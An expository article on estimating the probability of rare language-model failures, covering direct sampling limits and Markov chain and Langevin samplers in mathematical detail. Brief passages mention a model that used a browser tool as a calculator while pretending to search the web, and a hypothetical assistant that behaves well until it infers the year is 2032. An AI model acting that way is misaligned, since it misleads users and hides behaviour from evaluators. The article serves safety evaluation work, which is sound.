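# Estimating the Probability of Rare Model Failures with Markov Chain and Langevin Sampling

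## The probability to be estimated and why direct sampling falls short

Rare-failure estimation means estimating how often a trained model fails when failures are too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Structural engineers have an older version of this problem, which is estimating the probability that a building will collapse when collapses are very rare. One of their main tools is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that explore a large space of possibilities through a long sequence of random steps. The family includes Langevin samplers, whose steps follow a gradient, the direction in which some quantity rises fastest, with random noise added. Machine-learning researchers now use these samplers to look for inputs on which a neural network fails and to estimate how probable those inputs are.

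### Input distribution, failure event and score

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a compact form. Take a model M, a probability distribution D over its inputs, and a yes-or-no test C on its output. The failure probability is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D.

Their experiments, which Hilton (2025) described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, are a convenient example. The models are small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one to four layers. Each reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and ranks every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Under D, each input token is random and independent of the others. The model "fails" when its top-ranked next token is a token that the experimenters chose beforehand, such as "tree". The word "tree"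 is a harmless stand-in for an output that a developer would badly want to avoid.

The probability p depends only on the input distribution D and the failure event, which is the set of sequences that lead to "tree". Most samplers also need a score, a number that rises as the model comes closer to failing, with failure above a fixed threshold. The model ranks tokens by numbers called logits, so a natural score is the logit of "tree" minus the largest logit of any other token, with the threshold at zero. A sequence scoring −0.2 is close to failing and one scoring −15 is far from it, although the yes-or-no test returns "no" for both. The choice of score doesn't change p, but it may make failures much easier to find.

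The choice of input distribution can move p by orders of magnitude. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by drawing a random Gaussian vector and converting it into tokens with the help of a second language model. Swapping the second model changes the distribution of prompts, and with it the probability. They accordingly treat their results as reference measurements for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates in real use. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, take D to be a population of users in which a fraction η is hostile. Then

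p = (1 − η) · p(ordinary users) + η · p(hostile users).

Suppose ordinary users never trigger a failure, hostile users succeed once in a hundred tries, and one user in a thousand is hostile. Then the failure probability p is 10⁻⁵. If the hostile share grows tenfold, p rises to 10⁻⁴, even though the model hasn't changed. A claim like "this model fails once in a million" is therefore meaningful only if the input distribution is specified.

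D can even come from a red team, the people or programs that attack a model before release. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the team's procedure as a distribution over inputs and estimating the probability that it produces a catastrophic input. That probability can be positive even if the team has never found such an input.

The failure event usually depends on a grader, so the grader's mistakes affect p. Eshra and colleagues use a simple grader that counts the tokens in a reply and calls it a failure above a set length, which gives a score with many gradations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained judge that rates harmfulness as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with harm starting at 0.75. That scale is adequate for counting failures, but it would give little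 guidance to a sampler that has to move toward failure, since nearly every ordinary reply gets the lowest score. For catastrophic behaviour in general, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector with the properties its proposal needs.

### Random prompts and random replies

In normal use, a language model's software picks each token at random, using probabilities that the model computes, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, and the prompt alone determines the reply. Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout, which leaves the prompt as the only source of chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead holds one prompt fixed and estimates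 how often its replies fail.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, with no special wording to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully under greedy decoding. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, the share rose from the same 1.6% to 63.9%. A request counts toward these larger percentages even if only one of its 10,000 replies was harmful, so they don't measure how often a reply is harmful.

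*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) connects the two kinds of chance through the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the probability that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Averaging the elicitation probability over D gives p, but models that fail in very different ways can have the same p. Suppose one model fails on every prompt with probability one in a million, and another always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Both have p = 10⁻⁶. A filter on prompts might fix the second model but would not help the first. Jones and colleagues therefore also track the "behavior frequency", the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is zero for the first model and 10⁻⁶ for the second.

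One definition is enough for the mathematics. When an audience member raised the matter, Hilton pointed out that we can treat the random bits that drive the reply as part of the input. The model is then a fixed function again, and D covers prompts and random bits together.

### The error of direct sampling

Direct sampling is the obvious way to estimate p: draw n inputs independently from D, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by n. Its error is easy to derive. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the i-th run fails and 0 otherwise. Each Yᵢ has mean p. Since Yᵢ² = Yᵢ, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of n independent copies, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error:

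relative error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n) / p = sqrt((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p, the relative error is very nearly 1/sqrt(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of failures, and successful runs add almost nothing to it. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures and so about 100/p runs, which is 10⁸ runs when p = 10⁻⁶.

Wang and colleagues quote the same rule, which gives 10⁷ runs for a probability of 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues suggest that about 10⁶ runs may be enough for that probability. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one gives a rougher estimate. At a probability of 10⁻⁵, a million runs yield about ten failures and a relative error of 32%, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude but little more.

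When p is well below 1/n, relative error no longer describes the estimates well. Hilton and Wu gave their estimators a budget of about 100,000 model runs, for target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For a token with probability 10⁻⁸, direct sampling with that budget produces 0.001 failures on average, so about 999 in 1,000 experiments return an estimate of zero. The remaining one returns 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because its estimates average out to p over endless repetitions, but no single estimate is useful.

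If n independent trials show no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n for large n. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By the same algebra, when p is small, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| True p | Runs for 10% relative error | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
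|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100 thousand | 3 thousand |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 3 billion |

OpenAI has tried direct sampling on a scale few others could match. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. D here is close to the distribution one would want, but the method still cannot measure very low failure rates. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the limit in these experiments as one occurrence in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation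 of one million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is a little under 10%.

Their work also shows that the formula leaves out a large source of error. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of that gap to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, which no increase in n would have removed.

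### Why such small probabilities matter

Direct sampling falls short partly because evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models handle billions a day. Liu and colleagues cite a report of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ occurs about 2,500 times a day. A developer who ran a million tests without seeing a failure could claim an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability, which would still allow 7,500 failures a day.

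For a million queries, each with a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful output, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1. This product is actually the expected number of harmful outputs. The chance of at least one is about 63%, because some sets of a million queries produce none and others produce two or three.

Hilton gives more weight to another reason, that inputs change. For example, an assistant might behave well until it infers that the year is 2032, and then behave completely differently. It almost never makes that inference on today's inputs, so p is tiny now, but p would be close to one in 2032.

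An audience member asked Hilton why a probability under ordinary inputs should reveal anything about hostile or future ones. Hilton granted that any form of adversarial training faces the same difficulty, since somebody has to think of plausible situations to train against. The proposed workaround is to choose a deliberately broad input distribution D. For example, a tester who cannot write a convincing newspaper from 2032 can randomise the president's name and many other details, until some small fraction of the papers are ones the model would treat as real. The tester then needs an estimator that can detect a tiny probability, instead of one perfect forgery. I see no guarantee that the tester will randomise the right details, and Hilton offers the approach as a hope.

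If a new distribution makes no input more than R times as probable as D does, the new failure probability is at most R · p. After a thousandfold shift, an estimate of 10⁻⁹, if correct, guarantees a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶, whereas an estimate of 10⁻⁴ guarantees only 10⁻¹. The difference between two probabilities that both look negligible can therefore matter when the inputs change. But if the new users send inputs that D could never have produced, R is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit for models with new abilities or tools that old conversations never involve.

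### Markov chains, long-run distributions and tails

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which a fixed rule generates each state using only the one before it. In the "tree" example, a state is a whole input sequence. The rule might be to pick a position, propose another token for it, and accept the change with a probability that depends on the current and proposed sequences; otherwise the chain keeps the current sequence.

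Under mild conditions, chiefly that the chain can get from any region to any other, the share of time it spends in each region converges to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting point. These shares form the chain's long-run, or stationary, distribution. To sample from a target distribution, the designer constructs a rule for moving the chain whose stationary distribution matches the target, exactly or approximately. The early states still reflect the starting point, so users normally discard them as burn-in. Mixing refers to how quickly the influence of the starting point fades and how freely the chain moves over the whole target. When mixing is slow, successive states are nearly identical, and 10,000 of them may carry only as much information as 100 independent draws.

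Markov chains are especially suitable for rare events because they can sample from a distribution without computing its normalising constant. Many distributions of interest have a density of the form f(x)/Z, where f is easy to compute at any given x and Z, the normalising constant, is the total of f over all possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a sequence of only ten tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible values, too many to compute Z by listing them. An accept-or-stay rule needs only the ratio of two densities, in which Z cancels. A Langevin step needs the gradient of the logarithm of the density, where Z contributes only a constant with gradient zero.

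The shape of a density far from its centre also affects how a chain behaves. A light-tailed density, such as the Gaussian, falls at least as fast as some exponential. A heavy-tailed density, such as Student's t (a bell-shaped curve that statisticians use for small samples), falls more slowly than any exponential. The probability of a value above 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under a standard Gaussian and about 10⁻³ under a Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

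Writers on rare failures use "tail" in several senses. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as heavy-tailed. They use the word in the sense just given, for the far region of the space in which the sampler moves. Eshra and colleagues use "behavioral tails" for the high end of the score, where failures are by definition. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly describe safety training as pushing bad responses toward the tails of the distribution of outputs. When an analyst draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another, a few samples can end up with most of the total weight. People then say that the importance weights have a heavy tail, and here the term concerns the reliability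 of the estimate.

An input can have an extreme score and still lie at an ordinary distance from the centre of the input distribution. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with 1,000 coordinates, the score is the first coordinate, and the model fails whenever the score exceeds 4.75. The failure probability is then about 10⁻⁶. A typical input lies about 31.6 units from the centre and a typical failing input about 32.0, a difference well within the normal variation. A tester who searched for failures among the inputs farthest from the centre would therefore waste nearly all the effort.

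### Why the chain needs a different target

A better sampler for D does not by itself solve the problem of rare failures. Even if a Markov chain needed no burn-in and had exactly D as its long-run distribution, only a fraction p of its states would be failures, the same as for direct sampling. At p = 10⁻⁶, collecting 100 failures would still take about 10⁸ steps, and in practice usually more, because neighbouring states resemble each other. In the "tree" example, where independent draws from D take almost no compute, such a chain would be a slower way of doing direct sampling, however well it mixed.

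The chain becomes useful when its target distribution gives failures more probability than D does. One such target is D conditioned on the score being at least some level γ, which preserves the relative probabilities of the inputs that remain.

Conditioned target: D(x) · 1{s(x) ≥ γ} / Pr[s(x) ≥ γ]

Here s is the score, and 1{…} equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Eshra and colleagues use such targets over Gaussian vectors, and Parulekar and Liu use them over activations. For token sequences, Wu and Hilton instead tilt D smoothly toward high scores.

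Tilted target: D(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z

The constant T controls the strength of the tilt. When T is large, the target is almost D itself, and as T shrinks, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring inputs. Text of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so Z is finite and the target always exists. With continuous inputs, Z can be infinite, in which case the target does not exist. This happens, for example, when D is heavy-tailed and the score grows in proportion to distance from the origin, because the exponential factor then rises faster than D falls.

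When γ is the failure threshold, the denominator of the conditioned target is Pr[s(x) ≥ γ], which is p, the probability to be estimated. The chain can run without a value for p because normalising constants cancel. For the same reason, its output gives no information about p. Every state is a failure, so the observed failure rate is 100% whether p is 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹². Automated red teaming similarly produces a collection of failures but no failure rate. Dorman and colleagues call this kind of work rare event exploration and distinguish it from rare event estimation.

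Estimation therefore needs a further step to account for D. With a tilted target, importance sampling weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under the target. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar as a future extension of OpenAI's simulations, with a sample skewed toward misbehaviour and a later correction for the skew. With conditioned targets, multilevel splitting raises γ in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities, so five stages with a probability of one in ten each give 10⁻⁵. Wang and colleagues estimate that splitting needs roughly 10⁵ runs in total at that probability, compared with 10⁷ for direct sampling. This reduction depends on the chain covering all the inputs above each level. If the chain stays in one cluster of failures and misses another, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples may show no sign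 of the problem.

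## Unadjusted and adjusted samplers: how they move, and the bias and instability of each

A Markov chain used to sample failures needs a rule for moving from its current state x to the next. For continuous inputs, such as pixel values or Gaussian vectors, the standard rules are random-walk Metropolis, the unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) and the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). They differ in whether they use a gradient and whether they ever reject a move. In the formulas, π is the density of the target distribution and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn anew at each step.

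### Three rules for moving

Random-walk Metropolis adds noise to the current state, then decides whether to keep the result:

y = x + σξ

accept y with probability min(1, π(y)/π(x)); otherwise stay at x.

The sampler always accepts a move to a more probable state, and it accepts a move to a state one tenth as probable one time in ten. This acceptance rule needs no gradient, so it also works on token sequences, with a token swap in place of the Gaussian step.

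ULA uses the gradient and accepts everything:

x' = x + h∇log π(x) + √(2h) ξ.

Here ∇log π(x) is the gradient of the log density, and h is the step size. Without the noise term, the update would be gradient ascent, which climbs to the nearest peak and stops. For the tilted target D(x)·exp(s(x)/T)/Z, the gradient is ∇log D(x) + ∇s(x)/T, so each step balances staying plausible under the input distribution against raising the score.

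MALA takes the same step but treats it as a proposal:

1. Compute y = x + h∇log π(x) + √(2h) ξ.
2. Compute α(x, y) = min{1, π(y)q(y, x) / [π(x)q(x, y)]}, where q(x, y) is the density of proposing y from x. It is proportional to exp(−‖y − x − h∇log π(x)‖² / (4h)).
3. Move to y with probability α(x, y). Otherwise stay at x, and count x once more in any average.

The acceptance probability includes the proposal densities because a gradient step can be more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. For a standard Gaussian target in one dimension with h = 0.5, proposals from 3 centre on 1.5, but proposals from 1.5 centre on 0.75, so a move from 1.5 to 3 is proposed less often than the reverse. The correct acceptance probability for the move from 1.5 to 3 is 0.43. Using only π(y)/π(x) would give 0.03, and the chain would concentrate too much near the centre. Random-walk Metropolis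 can leave out the proposal densities because its proposals are symmetric, so the two densities cancel.

With the correction, a chain already distributed as π moves from x to y as often as from y to x, so its distribution stays π. The density of moves from x to y is the density of being at x and proposing y, multiplied by the acceptance probability. This product is the smaller of π(x)q(x, y) and π(y)q(y, x), which doesn't change if x and y are swapped. The balance holds for any step size h, so a bad h makes MALA slow but doesn't change the distribution it samples in the long run.

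### The Langevin diffusion and what discretising it changes

ULA is an approximation to the Langevin diffusion, a random process in continuous time:

dX = ∇log π(X) dt + √2 dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. The diffusion has π as its long-run distribution under mild conditions. At any point, the drift carries probability along at a rate π∇log π, while the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate ∇π. These are the same vector, because the gradient of log π is ∇π/π. The two flows cancel everywhere.

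A computer can rarely follow the diffusion exactly, so ULA computes the gradient, holds it fixed for h units of time, and then recomputes it. *Concentration of the Langevin Algorithm's Stationary Distribution* (2022) notes that the resulting chain's long-run distribution differs from π for any h above zero. Running the chain longer does not remove this bias.

*From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (Chok, 2026) compares the true diffusion with ULA on the standard Gaussian, where both have exact formulas. Over a time h, the diffusion goes from X to e^(−h)X plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − e^(−2h), while ULA goes from X to (1 − h)X plus Gaussian noise of variance 2h. At h = 0.1, the multipliers are close, at 0.905 and 0.900, but the noise variances are 0.181 and 0.200. ULA's variance is larger because its drift doesn't act on new noise until the next step, whereas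 the diffusion's drift starts shrinking noise as soon as it is added.

The long-run variance v of ULA must reproduce itself from one step to the next, so

v = (1 − h)²v + 2h, which gives v = 2/(2 − h).

For a standard normal target, the unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) converges to a stationary distribution only if its step size h satisfies |1 − h| < 1, or 0 < h < 2. At h = 0.1 the stationary variance is 1.053 and the standard deviation is 1.026, which is 2.6% too large. That error is small enough for most uses, but it nearly doubles the probability that X exceeds 5, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

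| Step size h | Standard deviation (true value 1) | P(X > 5) relative to the truth | Steps worth one independent draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 1.07 times | 199 |
| 0.1 | 1.026 | 1.9 times | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 26 times | 3 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 710 times | 1 |

The last column is for estimating the mean, and it shows the drawback of a very small h. Successive states of ULA have a correlation of 1 − h here, so (2 − h)/h steps carry as much information about the mean as one independent draw, and this number grows as h shrinks. At h = 1 the draws are independent, but their distribution is much too wide.

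The tail error is much larger than the error in the standard deviation because it grows exponentially with the square of the distance from the centre. The ratio of ULA's long-run density to the true density is √(1 − h/2) · exp(hx²/4). At h = 0.1, this ratio is 0.97 at the centre, 1.8 at x = 5 and about 12 at x = 10. On the same target, MALA accepts a proposed move from x to y with probability min{1, exp(h(x² − y²)/4)}. It therefore accepts every inward move and rejects just enough outward moves to remove ULA's excess tail density.

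A different discretisation can remove this error with almost no extra computation. The Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme, which Chok also covers, replaces ξ with the average of the current and previous noise vectors. On the standard Gaussian, the same algebra gives a long-run variance of exactly 1 for every stable step size. Some bias remains on other targets, although Chok recommends more accurate schemes in general as a way to reduce it.

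### Average distance and small tail probabilities

Theorists usually measure ULA's bias with the Wasserstein-2 distance, written W₂. Imagine turning one distribution into another by moving probability around. W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that the probability has to travel under the best plan. The best current bound for ULA comes from Pedrotti and Whalley (2026), in *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm*. They assume that the curvature of −log π lies between α and β in every direction and at every point. The ratio κ = β/α is the condition number, and it is large when the target is much wider in some directions than in others. For any h up to 1/β,

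W₂(target, ULA's long-run distribution) ≤ 6h√(κβd),

where d is the number of dimensions. Earlier bounds under the same assumptions shrank only with the square root of h. The new one is linear in h, and explicit calculations on Gaussians show that its dependence on h and d cannot be improved.

A small W₂ error guarantees almost nothing about rare failures. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the true W₂ distance at h = 0.1 is 0.026, which is compatible with a tail estimate that is hundreds of times too high or one that is zero. Suppose everything above 3.5 in a standard Gaussian, a share of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, is moved to just beyond 5. Almost none of that probability moves much more than 1.5 units, so the W₂ distance from the original Gaussian is below 0.024, yet P(X > 5) grows about 800 times. If everything above 5 is instead moved back to 5, the tail probability becomes zero and the W₂ distance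 stays close to zero.

A bound on W₂ can give a tail guarantee if W₂ is made extremely small. If a ULA state exceeds 5, then either the matching state of the true distribution exceeds 4.9 or the two are more than 0.1 apart. The first event has probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the second has probability at most W₂²/0.01. Keeping the second term below 10⁻⁷ requires W₂ below about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which Pedrotti and Whalley's bound guarantees at h ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶. The tail guarantee would then be P(X > 5) ≤ 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. ULA's actual tail probability is already slightly below that at h = 0.1, a step about 20,000 times larger. The guarantee requires a much smaller step because the theorem bounds W₂ rather than the tail probability itself.

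Changing the target reduces the error much more than shrinking the step does. Suppose the analyst tilts the standard Gaussian by exp(5x), which moves its centre to 5, runs ULA on the tilted target, and reweights each state above 5 by the known density ratio. With h = 0.1, the estimate is 2.4% too low, compared with 91% too high without tilting. With h = 0.5, it is 13% too low, compared with an error of a factor of 26 without tilting. Tilting helps because it puts the failures in the bulk of the chain's target, where ULA is accurate. This example is unusually easy, because the normalising constant of the tilted Gaussian is known and the failure region is a half-line. It still shows that ULA's tail bias is most damaging when the failures remain in the tail of the distribution the chain samples.

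Small errors in each coordinate add up in high dimensions. Lacker and Zhou (2025), in *A hierarchical entropy method for the delocalization of bias*, note that the squared W₂ bias of ULA typically grows in proportion to d. On the standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, ULA's states at h = 0.1 lie around 32.4 units from the centre. True draws lie around 31.6 units away, and their distance varies by only about 0.7, so the typical ULA state is farther out than most true draws.

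Lacker and Zhou also show that the bias in any small group of coordinates can depend on the size of the group rather than on d, provided that the coordinates interact sparsely or weakly. *Delocalization of bias in unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and underdamped Langevin* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to two samplers that add momentum. The result is useful if the failure depends on a few inputs, but a neural network's score can depend on thousands at once, and then the result doesn't rule out a large bias.

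### Explosion on light tails

Bias is at least a stable error. ULA can also fail outright on a target whose density falls faster than a Gaussian. Take a one-dimensional density proportional to exp(−x⁴), for which ∇log π(x) = −4x³. Leaving out the noise, a ULA step is

x' = x − 4hx³ = x(1 − 4hx²).

When 4hx² exceeds 2, the factor in brackets is below −1, so the step overshoots the centre and lands farther out on the other side. This happens when |x| exceeds 1/√(2h), which is about 7.07 for h = 0.01. From x = 8, the next states are about −12.5, 65 and −11,000, and one step later the chain is tens of billions of units from the centre. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14, which is too small to prevent this.

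This instability doesn't matter with h = 0.01 and a start near the centre, since a true draw exceeds the boundary of 7.07 with a probability of around e^(−2500). With h = 0.1, the boundary is at 2.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a noise term of about four standard deviations can carry the chain across, and a long run will eventually produce one. The starting point also matters, because a chain started at a strange input found by an attack may already be beyond the boundary.

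The tilted targets used for rare failures increase the risk of instability, because the term ∇s(x)/T grows as T shrinks. A step size that is stable under a mild tilt may become unstable as the tilt gets stronger.

Roberts and Tweedie (1996), in *Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations*, showed that ULA need not converge even where the diffusion does. Brosse, Durmus and colleagues (2017), in *The Tamed Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, cite their theorem that ULA is unstable if the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance from the centre. They also recall a sharper result for the density proportional to exp(−x⁴/4). For any step size h, if the starting point has a mean square of at least 2/h, the mean square of the chain goes to infinity, and the path diverges with positive probability. A Gaussian's gradient grows linearly, so stability depends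 on the step size, and for a standard Gaussian h must be below 2. With heavy tails, the problem is instead that the gradient shrinks towards zero far from the centre.

### Sticking in MALA

The Metropolis–Hastings correction stops the explosion because MALA rejects moves to places where the density is practically zero. But MALA can get stuck instead, which may be harder to notice. Starting from x = 8 on the same density, again with h = 0.01, it proposes a move to near −12.5, where log π is lower by about 20,000. The return move is even less plausible, since proposals from −12.5 centre on 65. The acceptance probability is therefore about e^(−100,000). MALA rejects the move, stays at 8, and keeps making and rejecting almost the same proposal for any practical run length.

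Roberts and Tweedie found that MALA need not converge exponentially fast in the number of steps (geometric ergodicity), even if the diffusion converges exponentially fast. For densities proportional to exp(−a‖x‖^b), with a positive, MALA loses this property when b is above 2. Random-walk Metropolis has no such limit on how light the tails can be. Starting from x = 8, with noise of the same size as MALA's, it proposes an inward move half the time, accepts it, and returns to the centre in a little over a hundred steps.

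The theorem often matters little in practice, because the region where MALA sticks can be so improbable that a chain started elsewhere never visits it. When estimating rare failures, however, the probability of that region has to be compared with the failure probability. A sticking region of probability 10⁻⁸ is harmless when computing a mean but could ruin an estimate of a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. If a chain sticks on a failing input, that input also appears thousands of times in the samples, which can be mistaken for many separate failures unless someone counts the distinct inputs.

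### Taming and the Barker proposal

ULA's explosion comes from multiplying the step size by a gradient of unlimited length. Taming limits it. Write U for −log π, so that ULA moves by −h∇U. Brosse and colleagues replace the gradient by

∇U(x) / (1 + h‖∇U(x)‖).

The denominator is close to 1 when the gradient is small, so little changes. As the gradient grows, the drift in one step approaches a length of 1 but never exceeds it. At x = 8 on the exp(−x⁴) density, ordinary ULA with h = 0.01 moves 20.5 units, while the tamed version moves 0.95 units, to about 7.05, and continues inward. Brosse and colleagues prove that the tamed chain is geometrically ergodic under conditions that allow the gradient to grow like any power of the distance.

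The tamed chain's long-run distribution is still not π, and taming can make tail probabilities less accurate because it weakens the inward pull most at far points, where that pull keeps the tail thin. On a standard Gaussian, the continuous diffusion with the tamed drift has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/h + log(1 + h|x|)/h²). At h = 0.1 this puts P(X > 5) at about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 30 times the true value, before adding any discretisation error. Plain ULA was off by a factor of 1.9. At h = 0.01 the tamed probability is still about 1.6 times the true value. A Gaussian doesn't need taming, but a user who applies it as a precaution would introduce this bias without noticing. An analyst who wants both stability and an exact target can use a capped gradient in a Metropolis–Hastings proposal, a variant that Roberts and Tweedie suggested.

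Lytras, Makras and Sabanis (2026), in *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity*, extend taming to functions U that have kinks, several valleys and fast-growing gradients all at once. Kinks matter for neural networks because the common ReLU unit, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, has one. The paper compares taming with gradient clipping, the usual remedy in deep learning, which caps the gradient's length at a preset value. When clipping is active, it distorts the motion by an amount that doesn't shrink with the step size, whereas the tamed drift approaches the true drift as the step size goes to zero.

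Their W₂ error shrinks with the fourth root of the step size. Cutting the guaranteed error tenfold therefore requires a step 10,000 times smaller and at least 10,000 times as many steps. The constants can also grow exponentially as the target becomes more concentrated, which reflects the time needed to cross between valleys.

The Barker proposal attacks the same weakness differently. Livingstone and Zanella (2019), in *The Barker proposal*, let the gradient influence the direction of a move but not its length. For each coordinate i, the algorithm draws a Gaussian number z, exactly as random-walk Metropolis would, and computes

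p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z · ∂ᵢlog π(x))).

It then adds z to the coordinate with probability p and subtracts it with probability 1 − p. If z points uphill, p is above one half, and on a steep slope it is practically 1. A Metropolis–Hastings step follows, with acceptance probability

min{1, [π(y)/π(x)] · ∏ᵢ [1 + exp((xᵢ − yᵢ)∂ᵢlog π(x))] / [1 + exp((yᵢ − xᵢ)∂ᵢlog π(y))]}.

Starting from x = 8 on the exp(−x⁴) density, with a noise scale of 0.14, the Barker algorithm always proposes an inward move of ordinary length and accepts it. It moves inward about twice as fast as random-walk Metropolis, which wastes half its proposals on outward moves. Livingstone and Zanella prove that the Barker algorithm is geometrically ergodic for densities proportional to exp(−a‖x‖^b) for every b above 1, including those on which MALA fails.

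They also show how much a badly chosen step size slows each method, as measured by the spectral gap. This is one minus the highest correlation that any function of the state can have between successive steps. If one coordinate of the target has only a fraction λ of the width that suits the step size, the gap shrinks in proportion to λ for random-walk Metropolis and the Barker method, but exponentially in a power of 1/λ for MALA.

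With h = 0.5 and a Gaussian coordinate whose standard deviation is 0.1, MALA's proposals from 0.1 centre on −4.9, which is 49 standard deviations from the mean on the other side. Random-walk Metropolis with the equivalent noise, σ = 1, still has about one proposal in eight accepted. Since nobody knows in advance how sharply a network's score curves in each direction, I think this robustness matters more in rare-failure work than a modest gain in speed.

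*Robust Approximate Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Barker Dynamics* (2024) presents an unadjusted Barker sampler, which drops the accept-or-reject step and uses noisy gradients. Its moves keep their usual length, but it is no longer guaranteed to sample from the exact target distribution.

### Step sizes, acceptance rates and costs

MALA users choose h mainly by the share of proposals accepted. Very high acceptance means the steps are too small, and very low acceptance means the chain hardly moves. Roberts and Rosenthal (1998), in *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions*, showed that the best acceptance rate in high dimensions is 0.574. During burn-in, users usually raise h when acceptance is above 0.574 and lower it when acceptance is below.

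For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and a step size h, averaging the acceptance formula over the long-run distribution gives an acceptance rate of about 2Φ(−√(dh³/8)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This rate depends only on the product dh³, so to hold it at 0.574, h must shrink in proportion to d^(−1/3). For d = 1,000, that means h ≈ 0.136, and doubling h cuts acceptance to roughly 12%.

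Smaller steps mean that more are needed, so the number of steps grows like d^(1/3) for MALA and like d for random-walk Metropolis. Going from one dimension to a thousand multiplies the number by 10 for MALA and by 1,000 for random-walk Metropolis. Livingstone and Zanella give preliminary results suggesting that the Barker proposal scales like MALA. All these results assume idealised targets, such as those with independent and identical coordinates, and chains that have already reached their long-run distribution.

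The acceptance rate is also an average over the places the chain has been. A chain can have a healthy overall rate of 57% and still reject nearly all proposals in a region it rarely enters or has not yet been started from. The rate is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in the tail, although it is a good guide to the chain's speed.

ULA needs one gradient per step. MALA needs the gradient and the density at the proposed point, but it can reuse both on the next step if it accepts the proposal. For a neural network, the gradient requires a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so random-walk Metropolis needs the least computation per step. MALA's smaller step size often adds more computation than its extra work per step. Chen and colleagues point out that keeping the acceptance rate reasonable can significantly raise the number of iterations,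 which is the main argument for unadjusted methods.

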